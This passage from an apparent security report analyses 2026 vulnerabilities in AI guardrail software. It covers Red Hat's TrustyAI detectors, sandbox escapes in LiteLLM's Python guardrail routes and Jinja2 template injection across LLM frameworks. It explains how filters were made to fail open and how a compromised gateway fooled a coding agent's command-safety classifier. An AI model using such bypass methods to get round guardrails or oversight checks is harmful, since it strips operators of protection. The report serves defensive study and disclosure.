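The detector accepted that schema from whoever sent the request. Schemas can refer to other schemas stored elsewhere, and the software library that read them followed such references to any web address or local file unless the calling program restricted this. Red Hat's *Bug 2498165 (CVE-2026-15143)* (2026) reports that the detector set no such restriction. This allowed server-side request forgery and let senders make the detector open local files.

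An attacker needed network access to the detector service, but no account and no action by a victim. The attacker could make the detector contact addresses of their choice, including the cloud metadata service and the control interface of Kubernetes, the system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. They could also make it open local files, such as the one holding its own access token. Red Hat scored the flaw at 9.3.

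The phrase "local file read" in the flaw's title overstates what the bug report demonstrates. The detector catches every error and does not return the fetched page or the file's contents to the caller. Security researchers call this a blind attack, because the attacker has to infer what happened from indirect signs. The detector still sends the request, which is dangerous if an internal service acts on it. The "high" rating for harm to confidentiality depends on an attacker being able to extract secrets through those indirect signs.

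CVE-2026-15378 has the same title, fault description and score as CVE-2026-15143. Red Hat's *Bug 2498941 (CVE-2026-15378)* (2026) also points to the same file, the same call to the same version of the software library, and the same code snapshot from the same internal audit. This is one programming flaw with two numbers, so a count of guardrail flaws should include it once. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15143* (2026) covers two detector images (packaged copies of the software), while MITRE's *CVE-2026-15378* (2026) covers only the orchestrator's image.

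The fixes also came separately. The table also includes a separate flaw in the same detectors, CVE-2026-15154, described below.

| | CVE-2026-15143 | CVE-2026-15378 | CVE-2026-15154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Unrestricted schema | Same as CVE-2026-15143 | Unrestricted pattern |
| Red Hat images listed | Built-in detectors, Hugging Face detectors | Orchestrator | Built-in detectors |
| Reported to Red Hat (2026) | 26 June | 10 July | 26 June |
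| Made public | 10 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| Score | 9.3 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| OpenShift AI versions with a fix | Probably 2.25 and 3.4; none shown for 3.3 | 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 | 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 |
| Date of the latest record | 10 November | 30 September | 30 September |

Red Hat has probably fixed CVE-2026-15143, but the evidence is indirect. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15143* (2026) shows that Red Hat replaced its general entry for OpenShift AI with entries for versions 3.4 and 2.25, adding references each time. NVD's change history shows that Red Hat made the same kind of edit to the pattern flaw's record when it released a fix. A customer could see CVE-2026-15378 marked as fixed for version 3.3 and conclude that the schema problem was gone, but that record covers only the orchestrator.

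The order of the repairs is also odd. On 11 August, Red Hat released new builds of both detector images for version 3.3. Red Hat's advisory *RHSA-2026:53263* lists 18 CVE numbers, including the one for the pattern flaw, which scored 6.5, but neither of the two for the schema flaw, which scored 9.3. Builds can include fixes that an advisory leaves out, so the new images may not have had the schema flaw, but the advisory gave customers no reason to think it was fixed.

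### A pattern that could stop the filter

The pattern detector searches text for regular expressions. A caller can name a built-in pattern or send a new one, and the detector passed new patterns straight to Python's matching software. Red Hat's *Bug 2498188 (CVE-2026-15154)* (2026) reports that the detector set no limits on matching time, pattern complexity or text length. This is a clear case of ReDoS as an injection flaw, because the attacker supplies the pattern.

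One request could contain a pattern that kept a worker process (one of the copies of the program that handle requests) busy indefinitely. The detector starts with four workers, so four such requests at once stopped it from answering anyone. If the orchestrator is set to fail closed, users then lose access to the model. If it is set to fail open, everyone's messages, including the attacker's, reach the model unchecked.

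The CVSS score of 6.5 reflects only the outage. Red Hat rated the harm to availability as high and the harm to confidentiality and integrity as none, although its statement in *CVE-2026-15154* mentions a bypass of guardrail protections. Counting the bypass as a "low" harm to integrity would raise the score to 7.1 and the severity from medium to high. CVSS scores a flaw in one component, so an operator who has chosen to fail open should account for the consequences of that choice separately.

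Red Hat also scored the pattern and schema flaws under different assumptions about who can reach the service. Rob Geada, the project's maintainer, confirmed that end users don't normally call the detectors directly, since requests pass through the orchestrator or another intermediary. Red Hat therefore scored the pattern flaw as an attack from an adjacent network, but it scored the schema flaw, which is in the same service, as an attack from any network. With the adjacent setting, the schema flaw would score 8.2 instead of 9.3.

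The technical details were public for 34 days before the first fixed builds came out on 11 August. The faulty code had never been in a numbered release of guardrails-detectors, because Red Hat builds OpenShift AI from the project's current development code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026) therefore identifies the project's own fix by a code change rather than a version number, so a company that tracks only numbered releases would have had no version to look up.

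### Access to the detectors, and NeMo Guardrails

Red Hat's *Bug 2498039 (CVE-2026-15044)* (2026) reports that its TrustyAI Service Operator, which sets up guardrail services automatically, let any program in the cluster use the orchestrator or NeMo Guardrails without logging in unless an administrator had added a particular setting. Even with login switched on, the orchestrator remained reachable by a second route that skipped the check, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2498058 (CVE-2026-15063)* (2026). Both flaws score 6.3. They concern access control rather than injection, but they make it less safe for an operator to assume that only trusted programs call a guardrail.

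CVE-2026-15044 is one of the few places where NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails appears in this record. The fault is in Red Hat's set-up program, not in NVIDIA's code. Red Hat notes in the report on the second route that its deployment of NeMo Guardrails does close the unprotected route when login is on. Neither report describes an injection flaw in the NeMo Guardrails library.

NeMo Guardrails is easy to confuse with the NeMo Framework, NVIDIA's software for building and training models. NVIDIA has published many CVEs for the Framework, but the two products have different code, so those CVEs are not evidence about NeMo Guardrails. Including them in a list of guardrail flaws would greatly inflate it.

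### What case reports can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure is possible. HiddenLayer identified the line of code that ran an argument as Python, and anyone can check this. The reports also show which assumption failed, which is useful to developers of other guardrails that accept rule files or patterns. None of these attacks came through the text under inspection, so the reports are much better evidence for the earlier argument that rules often run as code than for the argument about hostile messages.

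Case reports cannot show how common such flaws are, because the number of reports depends heavily on who looks for them. According to Red Hat's timelines, reports of the schema flaw and the pattern flaw arrived 22 seconds apart on 26 June, because both came from one AI-assisted audit. Without that audit, the same code in guardrails-detectors might still have had no reported flaws. Open-source projects are also easier for outsiders to inspect, while a company that runs its filter as a hosted service can fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone.

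The reports are equally weak evidence about attacks. CISA's entries list no known exploitation for any of the three Red Hat numbers, but CISA made those entries within four days of publication, which left little time for attacks to happen or be noticed. OpenCVE puts the chance of exploitation below 1% for both the schema flaw and the Hub flaw, but that figure is a statistical forecast, not a count of attacks. Nobody has published how many developers loaded RAIL files from strangers or how many clusters left their detectors open to other programs.

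Researchers therefore cannot use these cases to estimate the added yearly chance that a filter leads to a compromise, the figure that mattered most in the earlier calculation. To estimate it, they would have to examine each guardrail in a fixed sample with equal effort, publish both passes and failures, and find out how operators had deployed each one.

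## The LiteLLM custom-code guardrail

BerriAI's LiteLLM gateway runs some guardrail rules as Python by design, whereas Guardrails AI ran rule files as Python by mistake. An administrator writes a function and the gateway executes it on its own server, so security depends on restricting who can submit a function and what it can access. In 2026, researchers found failures in both restrictions. CVE-2026-40217 concerns the route for testing a guardrail, and CVE-2026-59821 concerns the route for putting one into production.

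### Why administrators write guardrails in Python

LiteLLM gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers, and companies also use it to set budgets. According to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, about a third of cloud environments contain it.

Ready-made filters don't cover a company's own rules, which might require hiding email addresses before a request goes to an outside provider or rejecting any answer that lacks a required field. With LiteLLM's helper functions, an administrator can write either rule in a few lines of code. Administrators could instead build and host a separate filtering service, which is more work but keeps the code off the gateway.

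An administrator can send this code to two kinds of address, or routes, on the gateway. The test route immediately runs the function on a sample message sent with it and returns the result. The production route saves the function as a guardrail and loads it into the running gateway, which then applies it to real traffic. Loading a guardrail also runs any code outside the function, so code sent to the production route could run before any message arrived.

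Both routes execute Python in the same process, with access to the same keys, so they need the same protection, which they did not have until version 1.82.0.

### A sandbox that searched for words

BerriAI had built its own sandbox for the test route. The sandbox refused any code whose source text contained forbidden words. It ran code that passed this check without Python's built-in functions, leaving only LiteLLM's helpers.

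*Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026), an advisory from the German security company X41 D-Sec, showed that an attacker could get past this check and run any command on the server. Like any deny-list for source code, the check could examine only the program's text, not what the program would do when run, and adding words to the list does not fix that.

The sandbox also had a deeper fault. Its helpers were ordinary Python functions, still connected to the rest of the interpreter, so submitted code could reach the built-in functions through them even though it had no direct access. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes how a team preparing for the hacking contest Pwn2Own found the flaw independently and judged the design unsound. STAR Labs and X41 escaped by different methods, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the design and not just in the choice of blocked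 words.

In a default configuration, an attacker needed the credential of a proxy administrator, LiteLLM's highest role, to reach the test route. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, states this plainly, but earlier texts were less clear. The summary in X41's advisory referred to authenticated users. X41's demonstration used the master key, the gateway's root credential, but the advisory mentioned only under workarounds that the route required this key. GCVE's *GHSA-3926-2JVF-FG29* (2026) shows that a database description from 10 April, two days after X41 published, mentioned only "remote attackers". Anyone who read only these short descriptions could easily have concluded that any employee with a gateway key could exploit the flaw.

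The default container runs LiteLLM as root, so code that escaped the sandbox could change any file in the container, including the gateway's own program. Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* points out that BerriAI also offers an image that runs under an ordinary account. That image would limit tampering, but it would not protect provider keys stored in the gateway's environment, because the gateway needs to read them under any account.

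### A production route without the checks

The production route lacked even this sandbox. According to the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-59821, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), creating or updating a guardrail skipped the test route's validation and sandboxing. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that the gateway did not search for forbidden words and left all of Python's built-in functions available. An attacker could therefore open files or run commands with ordinary Python.

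LiteLLM thus filtered code that ran once on a sample message but not code that ran on real traffic. An administrator who saw the test route reject a forbidden statement would reasonably have assumed that production would reject it too.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) classifies the test-route flaw as CWE-420, "unprotected alternate channel", which fits the production route much better. The record does not list code injection (CWE-94), the type X41 had used. A search for CWE-94 could therefore miss one of the best-documented guardrail flaws.

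### From X41's report to the repair

X41 identified the flaw in the test route on 13 February 2026 and built a demonstration. LiteLLM acknowledged the report on 18 February and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. On 19 February, Obsidian reported the flaw in the production route, along with two flaws in LiteLLM's permission system.

BerriAI merged a patch on 24 February, within the time it had given X41. The patch required the proxy-administrator role on every route that compiles guardrail code and removed the built-in functions from the production route. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821*, version 1.82.0 enforces the same code checks in production as on the test route, but X41 had defeated those checks 11 days before the merge. BerriAI closed one flaw by extending a sandbox it already had reason to think was broken. Code on the production route could presumably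 now escape the sandbox in the same way as code on the test route.

X41's timeline has no entry for the next month. X41 asked about the patch on 20 March and sent an urgent message on 24 March, when its email to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. On 25 March it brought in other contacts and the distros list, a private mailing list that gives operating-system distributors advance notice of flaws and limits how long they can stay secret. LiteLLM acknowledged the report again on 26 March and on 6 April, when it also asked X41 to resubmit through a GitHub page. On 7 April, X41 and members of the list pointed out that the secrecy period would end the next day. X41 published on 8 April, 54 days after finding the flaw, with no patch available.

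According to STAR Labs, attackers compromised LiteLLM's published packages in March, and BerriAI rebuilt its release system afterwards. This may explain some of the delay in March, but not why the February patch kept the word search.

On 15 April, soon after publication, BerriAI merged a fix that replaced its own sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing open-source tool. Obsidian dates the stable release with this fix, 1.83.10, to 22 April, and STAR Labs to 28 April. The attack method was therefore public for at least two weeks before operators could install a stable release that fixed the flaw. X41 advised them to block the test route in the web server in front of LiteLLM, keep the management interface off untrusted networks and stop running the gateway as root.

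| LiteLLM version | Test route | Production route |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81.8 to the last release before 1.82.0 | Word search, which X41 bypassed | No sandbox or code check |
| 1.82.0 to 1.83.9 | Same word search | Same checks as the test route |
| From 1.83.10 | RestrictedPython | RestrictedPython |

The maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-40217 is inconsistent about the last row. Its text gives 1.83.11 as the fixed version, but its version range ends before 1.83.10. The fix probably arrived in 1.83.10, because GitLab's record links to that stable release and BerriAI merged the new sandbox before it. Versions 1.83.11 and later include the fix under either reading.

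The maintainers' advisories assign CVE-2026-40217 to the test route and CVE-2026-59821 to the production route, but some accounts mix up the two flaws. Obsidian tracks the production route under CVE-2026-40217 because it published on 11 June, before CVE-2026-59821 existed. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) shows that the record for CVE-2026-59821 appeared on 8 July, more than four months after BerriAI merged the February patch. Zenity presents the availability of built-in functions as part of the test-route flaw, although Obsidian found that fault on the production route.

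### Later findings about the new sandbox

RestrictedPython analyses a program's structure rather than searching its text for words. It rejects some constructions and rewrites others so that sensitive operations first pass through guard functions, which the application supplies. This method is much sounder than BerriAI's, but its safety depends on RestrictedPython's own code and on how the application uses it.

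Researchers have since found flaws in RestrictedPython. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) describes one, public since 8 July, that let sandboxed code bypass some of the guard functions. Its severity score is 8.3, and RestrictedPython fixed it in version 8.3. According to GitLab's entry for the flaw, an attacker may then be able to run arbitrary code, but only if the surrounding application also handles objects from the sandbox unsafely. In October, GCVE's *Restrictedpython* added another sandbox escape, CVE-2026-76825.

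No public advisory ties either flaw to LiteLLM's guardrails. Whether the flaws affect them depends on which version of RestrictedPython a LiteLLM release installs and how LiteLLM wrote its guard functions. Operators should check the installed version of RestrictedPython as well as that of the gateway.

An application can undo the sandbox by giving the code unsafe tools, even when the sandboxing software works correctly. Agenta, another platform for building LLM applications, ran customers' evaluation code in RestrictedPython but also allowed the numerical package numpy. That let attackers escape the sandbox and run code on the server, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)*. LiteLLM gives guardrail code only its own helpers, which is safer. But helpers were also the weak point of the old sandbox, so every new helper needs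 the same scrutiny.

### Does an administrator gain anything?

Both flaws nominally require an administrator, and an administrator who is allowed to submit Python arguably gains nothing by escaping a sandbox. LiteLLM's design strongly supports this objection, because the gateway can start MCP servers, programs that connect models to outside tools, as processes on its own machine. STAR Labs found a source code comment in which the developers acknowledge that administrators can run arbitrary code this way and accept the risk because the feature requires the administrator role. Obsidian showed that the method still worked in version 1.88.0, long after the guardrail was repaired, and described it as a trade-off rather than a bug.

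STAR Labs built exploit chains against four successive versions of LiteLLM, and the last three chains ran code through the MCP feature instead of the guardrail sandbox. An attacker who has the master key but can't use the guardrail can often find another route. RestrictedPython therefore did not remove LiteLLM administrators' access to the server.

But the objection depends on the assumption that anyone using an administrator's credential is an administrator, and LiteLLM's record gives several reasons to doubt that. Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted the default master key or required no login. The maintainers acknowledge in their advisory for CVE-2026-59821 that the gateway could treat every caller as an administrator when the operator had set no master key. STAR Labs found that, under another optional setting, the gateway granted administrator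 rights when it could not reach its database.

Keys also leak. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM staff committed the master key of a sister product to a public repository in May 2026 and never revoked it, and an attacker used it in October. Some attacks need no key. On 6 December, OffSeq listed CVE-2026-145672, a flaw with a score of 10.0 that lets people read files on the gateway without logging in.

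An ordinary user could also become an administrator. Each LiteLLM key can carry a list of permitted routes, meant to restrict what the key can do. Obsidian found that the gateway also granted access to the routes on the list, and that ordinary users could write the list themselves (CVE-2026-47101). Another flaw let users change their own role (CVE-2026-47102). OSV's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026) describes a further way for any logged-in user to run code, through a configuration route that did not check for the administrator role. BerriAI fixed this flaw in version 1.83.0, but STAR Labs kept finding new ways to gain full control with an ordinary key in releases up to May.

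Before version 1.82.0, an ordinary user could exploit CVE-2026-47101 to install guardrail code without becoming an administrator. The exploit bypassed an earlier check on who could reach the production guardrail route, and the route did not check the caller's role again. The objection fails for these versions because a user who was only supposed to send requests to models could take control of the server.

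A genuine administrator's gain from the flaw is harder to judge. Zenity argues that a master key gives access only to the gateway, while the sandbox escape gives access to the server underneath. Someone with the master key can send requests through the company's accounts, but the gateway can log those requests and the operator can cut them off by changing one key. An attacker who controls the server can copy the provider keys and use them elsewhere. Obsidian adds that such an attacker could take the database password and the key that decrypts stored credentials, and read every conversation.

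An attacker who controls the server can also change the model's answers. In a demonstration, Obsidian routed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a compromised LiteLLM gateway. The gateway replaced a model's reply with a forged command, and the agent ran it on the developer's machine. Claude Code had a classifier meant to approve or refuse such commands, but its safety check also went through the gateway, which altered the context to make the command appear acceptable. A flaw in one guardrail could therefore disable another on a different machine.

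Zenity is right that the harm differs between the gateway and the server, but LiteLLM blurs the distinction by letting administrators start programs through the MCP feature. Obsidian therefore advises companies to treat the proxy-administrator role as access to the host and to limit who holds it. Giving the role to staff who manage budgets or write content rules gives them much more power than their jobs require, even without the guardrail flaws.

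### How the scores reflect the dispute

The published severity scores depend heavily on how each scorer answered the objection. The table also includes a score of 4.7 from GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), which helps separate the effect of the CVSS version from that of the scorer's judgment.

| Score | Flaw | CVSS version | Published by | Privileges required | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | CVE-2026-40217 (test) | 3.1 | OSV | Low | High |
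| 8.7 | CVE-2026-40217 (test) | 4.0 | X41 D-Sec | Low | High |
| 7.5 | CVE-2026-40217 (test) | 4.0 | OSV | High | High |
| 7.2 | CVE-2026-59821 (production) | 3.1 | Red Hat | High | High |
| 4.7 | CVE-2026-59821 (production) | 3.1 | GitLab | High | Low |
| 2.1 | CVE-2026-59821 (production) | 4.0 | MITRE | High | Low |

The scores of 8.8 and 7.5 appear side by side in the same OSV entry, one assuming that an attacker needs only an ordinary account and the other that they need an administrator's. The maintainers' text supports "high". Under version 3.1, a network attack with low complexity and no action by a victim has

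exploitability = 4.57 × (weight for privileges required),

where the weight is 0.62 for low privileges and 0.27 for high ones. Changing only this field lowers the test-route score from 8.8 to 7.2, exactly what Red Hat gave the production flaw.

The privileges field affects the score much less under version 4.0, and changing it in X41's scoring would lower 8.7 only to 8.6. Most of the drop to 7.5 comes from the complexity field, which the OSV entry also sets to "high". That setting is defensible, because version 4.0 counts bypassing a built-in defence as added complexity, and the test route had one.

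Every scorer assumed that an attacker exploiting the production flaw would be an administrator, but they disagreed about the harm. The score of 2.1 rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. Red Hat's 7.2 rates all three as high because a successful attacker can run any Python code inside the gateway and read its secrets. GitLab's 4.7 uses the same CVSS version as Red Hat's score but keeps the low ratings, so the gap between those two scores comes entirely from the harm ratings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists 2.1 and 7.2 on one page, labelling the same flaw both "low" and "high".

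Red Hat's reading is better. The "privileges required" field already accounts for the attacker being an administrator, so marking the harm as low for the same reason would count that fact twice. The maintainers also warn of arbitrary code execution and exposed secrets in their own advisory. They rated the harm from the test-route flaw as high, and that flaw lets an attacker run code in the same process as this one does.

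A company that immediately patches only flaws scored above 7 would have fixed the test route and postponed the production route if it relied on the score of 2.1. But the production flaw was easier to exploit because there was no sandbox to escape, and before version 1.82.0 an ordinary user could reach it.

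## Template injection in the frameworks around guardrails

Administrators who write LiteLLM's custom guardrails know they are writing code. Prompts look like ordinary text, but developers often write them as templates, which are open to template injection if untrusted text becomes part of the template itself. Researchers have found this flaw in several products for building or running AI applications, though few are safety products.

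### From template to prompt

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails includes a template for checking user messages. The template contains a company policy, a slot for the user's message and a question for the guard model about whether to block the message. The slot is a variable name inside double braces, the notation used by Jinja2, a Python template engine.

The engine first parses the template, separating the fixed text from the expressions in braces. It then evaluates each expression, in this case by looking up the user's message, and copies the result into the prompt. The engine does not search the copied message for further expressions.

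Suppose a user sends `{{ 6 * 7 }}`, which is a Jinja2 expression. If the application passes the message to the template engine as a value, the guard model receives the message exactly as the user typed it. If the application pastes the message into the template before the engine parses it, the engine evaluates the expression and the guard model receives "42". Even this harmless result is a fault in a guardrail, because the guard model has checked a different text from the one the user sent.

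Jinja2 expressions can read the properties of Python objects and call their methods. Every Python value, even a piece of text, has links to other parts of the interpreter. An unrestricted expression can follow these links to functions that run operating-system commands. LiteLLM's old guardrail sandbox had a similar weakness in its helper functions.

Passing untrusted text into a template through a slot protects the template engine from injection, much as a parameterised query protects a database. The text still reaches the guard model, so the guardrail can remain open to prompt injection.

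The policy can also go in a slot, as it does in one default guardrail prompt in Mozilla.ai's *Prompt & Content Catalog*. NVIDIA's example writes the policy into the template itself. The difference matters if an operator lets customers write their own policies, because a customer who can edit the template can also add expressions to it.

### Safety components and general frameworks

None of the eight products in the table is a guardrail. Giskard Checks comes closest because it tests AI systems against written rules, but developers run it during testing rather than on live traffic. LiteLLM's gateway runs guardrails, but its template injection flaw was in a separate feature for testing prompts. The other six are general-purpose software that a developer might build a guardrail on. Such a guardrail could be exposed to the flaw in the underlying software, but the table is not evidence that any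 guardrail was.

| Product and flaw | Kind of software | Who could supply the template | First fixed version | Score (CVSS version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard Checks, CVE-2026-40320 | Testing library | Anyone who can edit a test rule | 1.0.2b1 | 7.8 (3.1) |
| Giskard Agents, CVE-2026-34172 | Agent framework | A chat user, if the developer passes messages in directly | 0.3.4; 1.0.2b1 | 8.8 (3.1) |
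| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42203 | LLM gateway | Anyone with a gateway key | 1.83.7 | 8.6 (4.0) |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-65106 | Application framework | Users allowed to write templates | 0.3.80; 1.0.7 | 8.3 (4.0) |
| LangChainGo, CVE-2025-9556 | Application framework | Anyone whose text becomes part of a template | Not given by CERT/CC | 9.8 (3.1) |
| Haystack, CVE-2024-41950 | Application framework | Users allowed to build pipelines | 2.3.1 | 7.5 (3.1) |
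| llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359 | Library for running models | Whoever made the model file | 0.2.72 | 9.6 (3.1) |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Model server | Whoever made the model file | Probably 0.5.11 | 9.8 (3.1) |

### Two flaws at a maker of testing software

Giskard, which makes software for testing AI systems, also publishes Giskard Agents, a library for building applications that converse with a model. According to OSV's *GHSA-frv4-x25r-588m* (2026), the library's "chat" function silently parsed any text passed to its "message" parameter as a Jinja2 template. The names encouraged developers to pass in whatever a user had typed. A user of an application built this way could run commands on the server, read its files and see the passwords or keys in its environment.

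The library also had a safe method, which passed users' text to the template as values, and an application that used only this method for users' text was not vulnerable. An attack therefore depended on a mistake by the application's developer, but the library made that mistake very easy. The need for this mistake probably explains part of the difference between the two scores in Wiz's *CVE-2026-34172*, 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a field for circumstances that must exist before an attack can work, and the scorer marked it "present".

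Giskard Checks ran the rule itself as a template. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2488* (2026), an attacker had to change a test definition, perhaps in a shared project file, and wait for a developer to run the tests. As with the rule-file flaw in Guardrails AI, someone writing a rule in a configuration file had little reason to expect the software to execute part of it.

Giskard fixed Giskard Checks by no longer parsing rules as templates, which removed the cause. In Giskard Agents, it moved the templates into Jinja2's sandbox, which is meant to block the more dangerous expressions. The advisory does not mention any change to how "chat" treats its text, so "chat" presumably still evaluates a sum that a user puts in double braces.

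### Products that accept templates from users

Some products deliberately let users write templates. LiteLLM, for example, has a route for testing a prompt before deploying it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42203* (2026) reports that this route rendered the submitted template without a sandbox and checked only that the caller had a valid gateway key. An ordinary user could therefore run code inside the gateway and possibly read its provider keys and database credentials. The route for testing guardrails, by contrast, required an administrator's key by default.

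The flaw affected versions from 1.80.5 up to but not including 1.83.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42203* (2026). BerriAI fixed it by switching to a sandboxed template engine. The advisory reproduced by Safety recommended that operators who could not upgrade at once block the route in the web server in front of the gateway and review which keys could reach it. Version 1.83.7 still had the old guardrail sandbox.

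A second record, Averlon's *CVE-2026-37004*, seems to describe the same flaw. It lists versions up to 1.82.4 and a score of 9.8, and describes an attack that requires no login. Both accounts could be right for different configurations, since a gateway without a master key could accept any caller. The first record's version range is safer for operators to use, because the second leaves out the releases between 1.82.4 and 1.83.7.

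LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, had a narrower flaw. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6QV9-48XG-FC7F* (2025), it affected only applications that accepted whole templates from untrusted people. Applications with fixed templates were safe even if users supplied the values to fill them, and most applications had fixed templates or used none.

The clearest fault was in LangChain's f-string template format. Templates in this format could read an object's properties but could not call functions. An attacker could learn little if the application filled the template's slots with plain text, but if it passed in whole message objects, the attacker could follow their properties to sensitive data such as the server's environment variables. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.3, which fits applications that pass in message objects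 much better than those that pass in only plain text.

LangChain's fix allowed only simple variable names in the slots, but it was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) reported in April that dictionary and image templates had skipped the new check. The check also missed expressions nested inside formatting instructions, although these usually caused an error rather than revealing data. The incomplete fix was given a severity score of 5.3, and LangChain corrected it in versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28. As with LiteLLM's two guardrail routes, the developers had protected one route and left a similar one open.

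Haystack, another framework for AI applications, lets developers connect components into a pipeline. OSV's *CVE-2024-41950* reports that applications were vulnerable if they let users create and run pipelines from scratch. Wiz's *CVE-2024-41950* lists the affected components, which include prompt builders, one that adapts outputs and one that chooses where data goes next, so a search for this flaw only in prompts would have missed some of the affected code. Kodem's *CVE-2024-41950* lists a workaround that needs no sandbox, which is to let users choose only from templates prepared in advance.

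### Reading files without running code

LangChainGo, a version of LangChain for the Go programming language, used Gonja, a Go version of the template language Jinja2. The template language has commands for including other files, so developers can reuse text. An attacker who could add template commands to a prompt could use them to copy a file from the server into the result. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers coordinate disclosures, describes this flaw in *Langchaingo supports jinja2 and gonja for syntax parsing* (2025).

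According to CERT/CC, an attacker would need only access to the prompt of a chatbot built with LangChainGo. This applies to any such chatbot that parses the user's message as a template, but not to one that passes the message to a fixed template as a value, because the user then doesn't control the template.

The maintainer fixed the flaw by blocking access to the file system by default and adding a separate function for templates that need other files. The fix suits the problem well because few prompts need to read files from the server during rendering.

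The score of 9.8 in OSV's *CVE-2025-9556* (2025) overstates the effect that CERT/CC describes. The score is based on high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the direct harm from reading a file is only to confidentiality. With integrity and availability set to "none", the score would be 7.5. A stolen file could contain a password that allows further damage, depending on what the operator keeps on the server.

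### Templates inside downloaded models

A chat model is designed to take conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each message. The model's publisher often supplies this layout as a chat template, either in the model file or in a configuration file beside it, so anyone who downloads the model also downloads the template.

llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on one's own machine, trusted these templates. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) explains that it read the chat template from the model file and rendered it in Jinja2 without a sandbox. A malicious template could run code on the victim's machine when the victim loaded the model and started a chat. The attacker did not need to send a message, and an innocent first question was enough to trigger the code.

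LiteLLM had a similar flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-387* (2026) lists as CVE-2024-2952. The malicious template came from a model's configuration file. The 2026 template flaw was therefore at least LiteLLM's second involving Jinja templates.

In April 2026, almost two years after the llama-cpp-python advisory, CERT/CC reported the same mistake in SGLang, a server program for language models. SGLang's function for ranking documents by their relevance to a query rendered a model's chat template without a sandbox. The maintainers did not respond during the coordinated disclosure, so CERT/CC published its advisory without a patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the maintainers fixed the flaw in that release.

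An operator may download a guard model in the same way, and if the software that runs it treats its chat template as trusted, whoever published the file can run code on the guardrail's server. Neither advisory reports an attack on a guardrail, and the llama-cpp-python demonstration used an ordinary chat model.

### The sandbox and its limits

The usual fix is to run templates in a sandboxed engine, as GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine* recommends. A sandboxed engine checks what an expression tries to access while the template runs. NVIDIA added Jinja2's sandbox to NeMo Guardrails in version 0.11.0. By default, this sandbox refuses access to internal properties, including every property whose name starts with an underscore, which blocks the usual path from an ordinary value to the rest of the interpreter.

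The sandbox still permits most other properties and functions of the objects that an application passes in. Jinja's *Sandbox* documentation therefore advises developers to pass only the data a template needs and to avoid objects whose functions have side effects. It also warns that a short template can produce a very large output and use up the server's processor or memory, which could stall a guardrail much as ReDoS does.

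LangChain's 2025 fix included a stricter sandbox that blocked access to every property and function, so a template could only insert a named value. This broke existing templates and prevented legitimate uses, and LangChain removed the restriction in langchain-core 1.1.3. It now advises developers to use Jinja2 only for templates from trusted sources, because the language is too expressive to sandbox completely.

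Sandboxes also have bugs. NVD's *CVE-2024-56326 Detail* describes one in Jinja2's sandbox that let a template run any Python code. Python's text-formatting function can reach internal properties, so the sandbox intercepted direct calls to it. But a template could store a reference to the function and pass it to a filter, a small function that transforms a value, and the filter would then make the call.

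Jinja2 has no built-in filter that calls a function passed to it, so the attack worked only if the application had added one. The attacker also had to control the template. These conditions help explain the moderate score of 5.4. NeMo Guardrails adds its own filters, but the ones in NVIDIA's documentation only reformat or shorten conversations, and none is described as calling a function.

Jinja 3.1.5 fixed the bug in December 2024, but another sandbox breakout became public in March 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) reports that a template could obtain the same formatting function through Jinja2's own "attr" filter. This attack did not need a filter added by the application, so more applications were exposed. OSV's *CVE-2025-27516* lists 3.1.6 as the fixed version. A product that adopted the sandbox to fix a template flaw could therefore become vulnerable again if it kept an old version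 of Jinja2.

Jinja2 had a separate bug in the part that turns templates into Python. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026), an attacker who controlled both a template's content and its filename could use the bug to run code, whether or not the application used the sandbox.

An attacker had to control the template to exploit any of the three bugs. An application that keeps its templates fixed and passes in users' text as values would not have given ordinary users that control, even with an old version of Jinja2. The sandbox is most useful when an application has to accept templates from other people, as LiteLLM's prompt tester does, or when the template comes with a downloaded model.

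## Experiments on filters that are themselves language models

A guard model still has to read the user's message, however safely the template passes it on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often hostile text or images made guard models approve harmful content, stall, or block harmless requests.

### Why a guard model can be influenced

A guard model needs a policy, a question (such as whether some content breaks the policy) and the content itself. The software joins all three into one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Many guards then compare the probabilities of two possible next tokens:

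score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

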